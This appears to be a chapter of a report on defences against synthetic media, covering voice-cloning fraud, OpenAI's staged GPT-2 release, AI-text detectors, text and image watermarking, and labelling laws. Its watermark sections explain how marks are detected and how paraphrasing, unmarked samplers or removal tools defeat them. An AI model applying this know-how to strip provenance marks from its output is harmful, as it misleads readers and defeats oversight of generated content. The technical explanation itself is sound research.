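### Official figures on voice fraud

The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 was the first to have a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI report included 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million, roughly 4% of all reported losses. AARP puts older adults' share of the AI-related losses at $352 million.

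Voice cloning seems to account for a small part of the total. Scams that used a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in distress cost a little over $5 million, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. Frauds on businesses that used AI-written emails or cloned voices cost more than $30 million, iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 1% of the $3 billion that the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3) recorded for this kind of business fraud, and not much more than Arup lost in a single case.

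The true figures are probably higher, since victims who never realise that a voice was fake can't report it. The FBI warned that its AI count might be too low. Only $632 million of $8.6 billion in investment fraud was linked to AI. iTnews takes this as a sign that most victims miss AI's role, but many of those scams may not have used it. On present evidence, voice cloning is a serious threat to particular people and firms, but not a leading source of fraud losses.

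### How far detectors lagged

| Stage | Voice cloning | Detectors of fake speech | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 2017 | 2015 or earlier | −2 years or more |
| Tool for non-experts | January 2023 | 2024 | about +1 year |
| Wide deployment | 2023 | by 2026, for businesses | up to 3 years |
| Proven performance in the field | January 2024 | not yet | nearly 3 years so far |

The first row counts from Lyrebird. Cruder voice imitation dates from the late 1980s, and starting there would put detectors far behind. The 2024 tool is TrueMedia.org, the free service that supplied most of Deepfake-Eval-2024. For wide deployment, the Neural Defend report describes banks, call centres, phone companies and platforms as buyers of audio detection, but does not say when they started. Some banks may have had working detectors well before 2026 without disclosing them.

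### Regulators, prizes and Voice Engine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, responded to the Biden robocall within three weeks. On 8 February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so robocallers generally need consent before using them. It later fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. The ruling may deter political consultants and marketers, who can be traced, but is unlikely to deter fraudsters, whose calls were already illegal.

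The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ran a contest for new defences, the Voice Cloning Challenge, and announced the winners in April 2024. One entry was a detector. Another, DeFake, adds faint distortions to a recording before its owner publishes it, so that cloning software makes a poor copy of the voice. OriginStory uses sensors in the microphone to certify that a living person is speaking. DeFake can't protect recordings that are already public, and OriginStory is of little use until most microphones have it, a problem it shares with signed photographs.

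OpenAI tried holding back a generator, as it had with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. In March 2024 it announced Voice Engine, which could clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech, but gave only a small group of partners access because of the risk of misuse. A year later it still had not released the tool widely. OpenAI also urged banks to phase out voice log-in for accounts, which ASVspoof was designed to protect.

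Withholding Voice Engine can't have made voice cloning much harder to obtain, because ElevenLabs had been selling it for 14 months and anyone could download free cloning programs. The decision did keep one more good tool away from fraudsters, and perhaps gave banks some warning of what was coming.

### Calling back

The most practical defence against a cloned voice is to call the person back, rather than to listen more carefully. Huffman's *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (ConsumerAffairs, December 2026) advised people to protect their money by placing the call themselves. Someone who gets an urgent request hangs up, finds the person's number in their own records and rings it. This works even if a forger can copy a chief financial officer's voice perfectly, because the forger doesn't answer the officer's telephone.

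A firm can require a call back and a second person's approval before anyone sends a large payment, and families can agree on a code word. These checks are much older than voice cloning and work equally well against next year's generators. At Arup, the worker had been suspicious from the start, and a call to the officer's usual number would very likely have stopped the fraud.

Call-backs fail when people are too frightened to hang up, when they use a number the caller gave them, or when a criminal has taken over the real person's phone line. They also work only if the victim can reach that person, so the voters in New Hampshire could not have used one to check with President Biden.

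## GPT-2 and the attempt to delay a text generator

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. Over the next nine months it released larger and larger versions while it studied misuse and worked on detection with outside researchers. This is probably the clearest case in synthetic media of a developer trying differential technology development.

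### OpenAI's reasons

GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Given an opening, it can write an article by adding one likely word at a time. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. Its output often went wrong, but on familiar topics such as Brexit about half of the samples were reasonable, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

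OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing, so it released only a small version. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped that withholding it would reduce how many did so at first and give the AI community time to discuss the implications. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was the right one.

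At first OpenAI set no date for releasing the full model and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Published samples from all four sizes and began sharing the larger ones with partners |
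| August | 774 million | Published a report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Released a detector |

### What OpenAI and its partners learned

Four research institutions studied the unreleased model. OpenAI reported in August that a Cornell team had shown people GPT-2's articles, and that 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 further on extremist writing and used them to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors recognise GPT-2's output after someone has trained it further.

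OpenAI also looked for misuse of the versions it had already released. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no evidence of anyone doing it. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI's case for the final release relied partly on a Cornell survey in which people scored the text's credibility out of 10. The full model averaged 6.91 and the August version 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. But the May version had scored 6.07, and most of the increase since then had come with the August release. A developer who compares each version only with the one before can release a much more capable model in small steps without ever seeing a large increase in risk.

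### A detector that was right 95% of the time

The detector that OpenAI released in November recognised about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI did not think this was enough for a detector working alone. In August it had estimated that a deployed system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of synthetic text.

The difference between 95% and 99.9% accuracy has a large effect when synthetic text is rare. If one article in 100 is synthetic, and a detector is 95% accurate on both synthetic and human-written text, about 16% of its alarms are correct. At 99.9% accuracy, about 91% are correct.

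Publishing the detector also let forgers test their text against it. OpenAI accepted that risk to help other researchers, and recommended combining detectors with human judgment, public education and metadata such as an account's posting history. In August, OpenAI had set a demanding standard for a working defence, but it released the full model three months later without meeting that standard.

### Copies and critics

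By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some cooperated. Connor Leahy, a student, planned to publish his copy on 1 July, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and another AI safety researcher. He had come to think that researchers should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous. Little was at stake in his case because his copy, as he conceded in *Addendum*, performed significantly worse than the original.

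Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized GPT-2 after OpenAI's August release and before its final one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of computing, which Google provided. The students had no previous experience with language models, but their copy performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard text collections they tried. The public therefore waited a little over six months for a full-sized model, rather than the nine months OpenAI took to release its own.

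Jack Clark, who had worked on the release at OpenAI, later suspected that withholding GPT-2 had encouraged such copies. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) argued that fewer people would have felt driven to prove OpenAI wrong if it had published the model. The students' full title, which ends "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", gives that some support. But the students also wanted to help defenders, and nobody can say how many copies there would have been if OpenAI had not withheld the model.

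Other critics thought the danger was exaggerated. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. People are harder to fool once they know that photographs can be altered, but knowing about a virus does not protect them from it. He therefore wanted the public to see what GPT-2 could do. He also doubted that its output was good enough to misuse, pointing out that a unicorn in OpenAI's showcase story has one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

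The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang's analogy also fits some of the feared uses poorly. Public scepticism gives some protection against a fake news story, but much less against a flood of fake product reviews, because each review is plausible and the harm comes from the quantity. OpenAI's refusal to publish may also have raised awareness more than an ordinary release would have, because it got so much press coverage.

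Zhang was right about GPT-2 in the short run, as far as anyone knows, but OpenAI was right about what would eventually happen. Clark wrote that all the misuses OpenAI listed had occurred by 2024, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that they had so far mattered less than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, mass-producing low-grade web content for money.

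### Grover, a generator that detects its own output

The strongest argument against holding back GPT-2 came from people working on defences. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a generator about as large as GPT-2 that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and website. Readers' average trust in articles from propaganda sites rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3 when Grover rewrote the articles.

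The researchers then turned Grover into a detector by training it further on 5,000 of its own articles and 5,000 real ones. It could tell the two kinds apart with 92% accuracy. The best existing detectors, given the same examples, reached 73%.

One reason may be the way generators choose words. At each step, Grover gives every possible next word a probability. If the program chose freely from the whole list, it would occasionally pick a very strange word, and the article would drift further from normal English as it went on. So the program discards the least likely words, for example those with a combined probability of 4%, and chooses from the rest. This makes the text read better but leaves a trace, because human writers sometimes use unlikely words.

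Suppose that 4% of a person's words, chosen independently, come from the part of the list that the program discards. The chance that a 100-word passage contains none of them is 0.96 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 1.7%. In general, if the program keeps the words that make up a share *p* of the probability, then

chance that *n* human-written words all come from the kept part = *p*^*n*.

A long article with no unlikely words is therefore probably synthetic. To detect this, however, a detector must judge which words are unlikely in roughly the same way as the generator. Grover does, and Zellers and colleagues thought this might explain its success.

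### Whether the defence needs the generator first

Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing generators is critical, and that if developers keep them private "there will be little recourse against adversarial attacks". If they were right, delaying a generator also delays the defence against it, so the sequencing Bostrom recommended could not work for text.

Their evidence supports a weaker claim. Part of Grover's advantage as a detector was its size. A Grover with 355 million parameters scored 79.5% on articles from the largest Grover, which had 1.5 billion, while a GPT-2 with 355 million scored 70.1%. Grover was also trained on news articles, and GPT-2 on web pages in general. Being related to the generator helped, but probably less than the headline figures suggest.

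OpenAI's detector is better evidence against the argument. OpenAI built it from RoBERTa, a network designed to analyse text rather than write it. The larger of its two versions had less than a quarter of GPT-2's parameters, yet it recognised about 95% of GPT-2's output after training on samples of that output. The two tests differed too much to rank the detectors, but a defender evidently does not have to use the generator as the detector.

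Developers can publish samples without releasing the generator, as OpenAI did in May 2019 with about 250,000 samples from each model and setting. Even a few samples may help train a detector. When Zellers and colleagues used between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover model and filled the rest of the training set with articles from a smaller one, their detector's accuracy was about 78%. Without the smaller model's articles, it was close to 50%, about the same as guessing.

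Published samples are not enough to prepare defenders for a forger who trains a generator further or changes how it chooses words. Defenders need to make the same changes themselves, but they can do so with private access to the model. The team in Texas was studying this problem on GPT-2 before the public could download the full model.

In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers explained that his team had published Grover's smaller models but shared the largest only with research teams that applied, more than 30 of them. He found vetting the applicants slow and disliked that his team had made up the rules on its own. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that researchers would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

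A model shared privately can leak. The developer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, at first let people use it only through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A leak would end the delay, but defenders would be no worse off than if the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day.

Developers usually need a generator to exist before they can build a text detector, and they need samples of its output or access to it. The generator doesn't have to be public by then, so it is still possible to release the detector first.

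### OpenAI's classifier and later text detectors

ChatGPT made text generation available to anyone with a web browser in November 2022. Two months later, OpenAI released a free classifier to detect text generated by many companies' models. On a set of difficult English texts, it caught 26% of the AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing, according to The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for “Low Rate of Accuracy”*.

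If 100 of 1,000 student essays were AI-written, a detector with the error rates of OpenAI's classifier would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the human-written essays. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, less than six months after its launch. In a note added to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), OpenAI gave low accuracy as the reason and mentioned research into provenance for text, a field that includes watermarks.

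The fall from 95% to 26% exaggerates how much detection had worsened, because the 2019 detector had to recognise only one model and its test was easier. But OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that larger models would be harder to detect.

Universities adopted detectors anyway. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used, had announced that its AI detector had checked 65 million essays in three months. If humans had written all of them, even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would have wrongly flagged 325,000 essays.

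Detectors were much more likely to wrongly flag some groups of writers than others. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average the detectors classified 61% of them as AI-written, although they made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. The sample was small, but the error rate was too high to be due to chance.

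The best commercial detectors have since become much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, compared three of them with a free one on human and AI texts of many kinds and lengths. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged almost no human writing and missed almost no AI writing. It was the only one that could keep false alarms to 0.5% without missing many more AI texts, and it held up fairly well against "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to avoid detection. The free detector did far worse than the commercial ones.

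People can also learn to recognise AI text. In another 2025 experiment, five people who often used chatbots for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

These results suggest that the models of early 2025 were still some way from the theoretical limit on detection. They do not show how well detectors work on text from newer models, or on essays that a student wrote and a chatbot then polished, where "AI-written" has no clear meaning. A university would still be unwise to punish a student based only on a detector's result.

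### The lag for text

| Stage | Text generators | Detectors of AI text | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | February 2019 | May 2019 (Grover) | +3 months |
| Tool for non-experts | May 2019 | June 2019 (Grover's website) | about +1 month |
| Wide deployment | November 2022 | about April 2023 (Turnitin) | about +5 months |
| Proven performance in the field | 2023 | not yet | about 3 years so far |

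The first row counts from GPT-2, though cruder text generators are much older. The generator in the second row is TalkToTransformer, a website that let anyone try the smaller versions of GPT-2. The last row is debatable, because Pangram's results might justify calling it proven for some jobs, such as choosing which product reviews to check by hand.

Detectors came into wide use faster for text than for video or speech, but universities were using them on millions of students before anyone had shown that they worked. Deploying a defence quickly can therefore also do harm, in this case to honest students.

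### What the delay bought

OpenAI's delay produced useful research, a large set of samples and a fairly good detector for one model. The AI company Hugging Face and Grover's developers followed OpenAI's example by holding back large models, and OpenAI concluded in its six-month report that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. There is no sign that the delay prevented harm, because there is little sign that anyone wanted to misuse GPT-2 in 2019. Clark came to think that OpenAI had pictured an attacker as skilled as itself, whereas misuse at scale had to wait for tools that were very easy to use.

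OpenAI could not have kept others from having a similar model for long either. Willison (2026) quotes figures from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that put the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 at about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026. On average, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year, which is fast enough to halve it in about nine months.

The delay would have mattered only if somebody had used it to build a defence against later generators. A detector for GPT-2 alone was of little use by 2023. Defenders would have needed a detector that wrongly flagged no more than about one human text in 1,000, and a team with the money and early access to retrain it for each new model. Email providers and social platforms would have had to install it, alongside checks for accounts that post in bulk, which also work against human spammers. Developers could also have agreed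 on a watermark for their future products, which would have covered ChatGPT but not models that people could download and alter.

Nine months was probably too short for all of that. But defenders had three years between OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 and the arrival of ChatGPT, without anyone having to withhold anything. OpenAI's 2023 classifier suggests that even the company that had warned of the danger made little progress on detection in those years.

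## Watermarks and labelling rules for AI-generated content

Unlike detectors, watermarks could have been released on the same day as the generators they mark. Whether they stayed in place depended on who controlled the generator, and that control differed greatly between two image generators released in 2022.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made pictures from typed descriptions, in April 2022. It ran only on OpenAI's computers, and people had to join a waiting list. OpenAI could refuse requests for sexual or violent pictures, suspend users and tighten the rules at any time, and nobody outside the company could switch off the filter. The company also put a row of small coloured squares in the corner of each picture, but anyone could crop them off.

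The start-up Stability AI released a rival, Stable Diffusion, with open weights that August. The official program put an invisible watermark into every picture and blacked out pictures that a filter flagged as sexual. Both steps ran after the model had made the picture, so a user could disable them by changing a few lines of code. The licence forbade many harmful uses, but Stability AI couldn't see what people did with the model on their own machines.

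OpenAI's controls kept working on DALL-E 2, but from August anyone OpenAI refused could use Stable Diffusion instead. Holding back DALL-E 2 therefore delayed public access to this kind of generator by about four months. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out.

Google launched an invisible watermark for AI-generated images more than two years before it gave the public an easy way to check for it. In July 2023, several AI companies promised the Biden White House "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-made audio and visual content, in commitments that Indicator now describes as defunct. Google launched its image watermark, SynthID, that August. It extended SynthID to text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024, and in May 2025 it announced a website for checking content. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) still listed access to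 the checker as limited that July. In November 2025, Google let ordinary users check pictures in the Gemini app.

### How a green-list watermark works

A program can hide a signal in text without adding spelling mistakes, because a language model often has several good choices for the next word and the program can leave a pattern in those choices. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple way to do this, in which the program takes four steps for each new word.

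1. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score. A higher score means a more likely word.
2. The program feeds the previous word and a secret key into a random number generator.
3. The generator's numbers split the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share *γ* of the words, and a red list with the rest. Each previous word gives a different split.
4. The program adds a small bonus, *δ*, to the score of every green word, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a word.

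Real models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the method is the same.

The bonus multiplies a green word's odds against a red one by *e*^*δ*, or about 7.4 if *δ* is 2. If "sofa" and "couch" are equally likely and only "sofa" is green, the chance of "sofa" rises from 50% to 88%, a change few readers would mind. After "Once upon a", the model might give "time" a probability of 99.9%. If "time" is red and every alternative is green, its probability still falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore mainly affects words that have equally good alternatives, and it has little effect on a formula or a list of dates, where there are few such words.

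To check a text, someone needs the key but not the model. The checking program rebuilds the green list for each word and counts how many words are green. Text written without the key should have a green share of about *γ*, because the lists are random. If *s* of the text's *T* words are green, the program computes

*z* = (*s* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The *z*-score is the number of green words above the number expected by chance, divided by the typical size of chance variation. With *γ* = 0.5, a 200-word text should have about 100 green words by chance, with a typical variation of √50, or about 7.1. If it has 130, *z* is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that a *z* above 4 should occur by chance in only about 3 out of 100,000 texts.

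Watermarks are much harder to detect in short texts. If 26 of 40 words are green, the share is still 65%, but *z* is only 1.9, and about one in 35 unmarked texts would score at least that high by chance.

Editing weakens the signal by more than the share of words changed. If someone replaces a quarter of the 200 words at random, each replacement also changes the green list for the next word, so only about 56% of the words (0.75 × 0.75) keep both their original form and their original list. The expected excess falls from 30 green words to about 17, and *z* falls from 4.2 to 2.4.

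The stated false-alarm rate is also somewhat optimistic, because the *z* test is an approximation and gives more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts, according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025). But plain or predictable English should not make a text look watermarked, because the key does not depend on the writer's style. This is a clear advantage over the text detectors that wrongly flagged so many non-native speakers.

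### Watermarks that keep the model's probabilities

The green list makes some words more likely than the model would have made them. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a method that avoids this. The key and the preceding words give each candidate word a number *r* between 0 and 1. If the model gives the word a probability *p*, the program picks the word with the highest

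*r*^(1/*p*).

For example, "sofa" might have a probability of 0.8 and an *r* of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.42. "Couch", with a probability of 0.2 and an *r* of 0.9, scores 0.59 and is chosen. Over many contexts, "couch" is still chosen only 20% of the time, which matches its probability. The checker looks at the *r* values of the chosen words, which tend to be high in watermarked text and average 0.5 in other text.

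SynthID's text version belongs to the same family, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID's. Anthropic compares the method to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi instead of dice. The players find the moves as unpredictable as dice rolls, but someone who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards. Google tried SynthID on part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in how often users gave answers a thumbs up or thumbs down.

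One drawback is that the key can completely determine the choice of word, so a user who asks the same question twice may get the same answer. OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, limits how much of the randomness the watermark uses up. Its lead author, Li Xiang, gave *China Science Daily* an example in Fan's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* ("AI's writing starts to carry a secret signal", 2026). If a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold", half of the possible keys could make "warm" 70% likely and the other half could make it 30% likely. Averaged over all the keys, each word still has an even chance, and with any one key the model can still say either.

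Li's team found that textGrain recognised about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Those lengths are roughly 150 and 300 words, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. In an editing test, textGrain recognised 92% of unedited 400-token passages, 66% when 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% when 25% were replaced.

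A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for most automatic uses. If 100 essays out of 10,000 carry the watermark, a checker that finds 95 of them would also wrongly flag 99 others, so about half of its alarms would be wrong. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2 December 2026) reports detection rates of 91% to 95% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the same example, about nine alarms in ten would then be right. The two companies tested different texts, so this doesn't show that Mistral's method is better, but it suggests that a watermark can meet a strict standard on unedited text. As of August, Anthropic had published no error rates (The Next Web, 2026).

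### Why images hold a watermark better

Text has less room for a hidden watermark than an image does. A 300-word answer contains a few hundred word choices, many of them forced, whereas a picture has millions of pixels, most of which can be made very slightly lighter or darker without anyone noticing.

A simple image watermark could use a key to pick half of the pixels in a one-million-pixel picture, raise their brightness by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, and lower the rest by 1. A checker with the key adds up the brightness of the first half and subtracts that of the second. In an unmarked picture, the result should differ from zero only by chance. If brightness typically varies by 50 across the picture, that chance difference is about 50 × √1,000,000, or 50,000. The watermark adds 1,000,000, which is about 20 times the typical chance difference (*z* ≈ 20). Even if compression removed three-quarters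 of the pattern's strength, *z* would be about 5.

This simple version fails if someone crops or resizes the picture, because the checker can no longer match each pixel to its original position. Google therefore trained two neural networks together, one to add the pattern and the other to find it after such changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* describes SynthID's image marks as designed to survive screenshots, resizing and compression. Content Credentials don't survive a screenshot, but they can record much more about a picture's history. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* recommends using both where possible, and OpenAI has put SynthID marks on its images alongside credentials since May 2026.

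### The text watermark that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had a working text watermark long before textGrain. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*, citing a Wall Street Journal report of August 2024, says the technology had been ready for nearly a year. In a survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had a watermark.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. BTW Media's *OpenAI's text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* reports that the company thought bad actors could easily bypass the watermark, and that it might discourage non-native English speakers from using AI to help them write.

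Both concerns were reasonable. A watermark weakened by light rewording won't stop a propagandist, and a teacher may not distinguish a student who had ChatGPT write an essay from one who had it correct the English. But plenty of students hand in chatbot text unchanged, and a watermark would have caught many of them. The survey result probably mattered too. If only one company marks its text, it risks losing customers to competitors, and a rule that covers every company largely removes that risk.

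OpenAI announced textGrain in response to European law, about three years after its earlier watermark was ready. textGrain may well be better than the earlier watermark, since it matched or beat the alternatives in OpenAI's tests. Still, the timing suggests that the main obstacle for much of those three years was not technical.

### Open weights, separate keys and restricted checkers

Text watermarks are usually added by the program that picks the words, not by the model's weights. People who download open weights can therefore run them with a program that adds no watermark, just as Stable Diffusion's users could remove its mark. Unusual settings can also interfere with a watermark on a company's own servers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that several older Claude models may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

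Determined users can also remove watermarks from the output of cooperating companies. CREATe, a copyright research centre, reports that a developer has already released a tool to do this.

Each company has its own watermark key, so a checker for Claude's text can't recognise ChatGPT's. A teacher would have to run an essay through every company's checker. With ten independent checkers, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, an essay written without AI would have a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of at least one false alarm. A study for the European Commission (May 2026) found existing text-marking techniques promising. One of its five criteria was whether a single approach could detect text from any provider.

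Most people can't use the checkers for text watermarks. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most readers can't test for Claude's mark. In early December 2026, Anthropic offered its checker only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and schools, and to some businesses. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. Restricting access prevents forgers from testing their text against the checker, but it also means that a student accused of cheating usually can't check the evidence.

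A watermark doesn't show who had the ideas. If a press officer writes a statement in German and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word. If Claude only corrects the spelling, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected.

### The rules in Europe, China and California

| Place | In force | What generator companies must mark | Duties for platforms that spread the content |
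|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2026; December 2026 for older systems | Images, video, audio and text | Few under this rule |
| China | September 2025 | Images, video, audio and text | Check for marks and label posts |
| California | August 2026 | Images, video and audio | From January 2027 |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can read. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it until 2 December for systems already on the market, as Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* explains. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, confirms that this grace period has expired. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

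People and companies that use generators have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text about matters of public interest. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* notes that the text is exempt if a human has properly reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how providers can comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), its main requirement is that providers use at least two kinds of mark in most cases, because no single method is reliable enough. A picture, for instance, should carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text can't hold metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens is exempt.

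The code's watermarking exemption for texts under 200 tokens makes technical sense. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. But 200 tokens is about 150 words, longer than most fake product reviews and social media comments, so the requirement doesn't cover some of the misuse that OpenAI feared when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

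About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-generator developer Black Forest Labs among them.

Companies then moved quickly. By early December, Anthropic had listed text watermarks for 19 Claude models, including Claude Opus 3 from 2024. It applied them worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit them to Europe. OpenAI chose to make watermarks the default only for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and to let business customers elsewhere turn them on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

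China's measures took effect almost a year before Europe's and require more. Companies must put a visible label on content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. They mark an unlabelled file as possibly synthetic if the uploader says it is synthetic, and as suspected synthetic if they find signs of AI themselves. The measures also forbid people to remove or forge labels. A company may supply content without a visible label to users who ask for it and accept responsibility, if the company keeps a record.

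The United States has no federal requirement to watermark or label AI-generated content. According to CEPA, a think tank, California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not text, and to offer people a tool for detecting them. The law was due to take effect in January 2026, but California postponed it to 2 August, the same day as the EU's rules. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment will require large platforms to show users the provenance information in files. From 2028, it will also require makers of new cameras and phones to offer to record that information.

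### How much the public sees

Even the best two platforms in Indicator's March 2026 audit labelled only two-thirds of the audit's AI posts, although platforms had already applied billions of labels. One reason is that labelling depends on several steps between generator and viewer, and the losses at each step multiply. Suppose 80% of the AI pictures on a platform come from generators that mark their output, 90% of those marks survive uploading, and the platform shows a label for half of the marks it receives. Viewers then see a label on 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%, of the AI pictures. Watermarks that always survived uploading would raise that only to 40%, while showing a label for every mark received would raise it to 72%.

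The digital forensics researcher Hany Farid told Indicator that labelling "is not the highest priority for platforms". European law does little to change this, because its marking rule applies to the companies that make generators. Some of these companies, such as Google and Meta, also own platforms, but the rule doesn't require them to display other companies' marks.

People cannot yet rely on checking an item themselves. In August 2026, when the European and Californian rules took effect, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found detectors from six and fooled all but one.

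### The lag for watermarks

| Stage | Image watermarks | Lag | Text watermarks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1990s | −15 years or more | 2022 | about +3 years |
| Tool for non-experts | November 2025 | about +3 years | not yet for ChatGPT or Claude | more than 7 years |
| Wide deployment | 2025 (Google); May 2026 (OpenAI) | +2 to +3 years | 2024 (Gemini); late 2026 (ChatGPT in the EU) | about +1½ or +4 years |
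| Proven performance in the field | not yet | more than 3 years | not yet | more than 3 years |

The lags are measured from the same generator dates as before. Researchers developed the image watermarks of the 1990s for copyright, and some of them would not have survived modern editing. The second row gives the date when the public could check for a mark, because a hidden mark that only its maker can read is of no direct use to a reader. The seven-year figure is counted from the GPT-2 website of May 2019, and would be about four years if counted from ChatGPT.

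## Sexual images made without consent

In 2019 Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. About 96% were pornographic. Most put the faces of famous women onto other people's bodies, and they had drawn more than 134 million views, according to DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019). IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reported that Deeptrace found no pornographic deepfakes of men.

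Deeptrace's 96% figure is the pornographic share of the deepfake videos it could find. More than 13,000 of those videos were on nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography, which are easy to search, whereas a fake sent privately to a company's accountant would not have turned up. But even if Deeptrace had missed as many non-pornographic deepfakes as it found videos in total, nearly half of all deepfakes would still have been pornographic.

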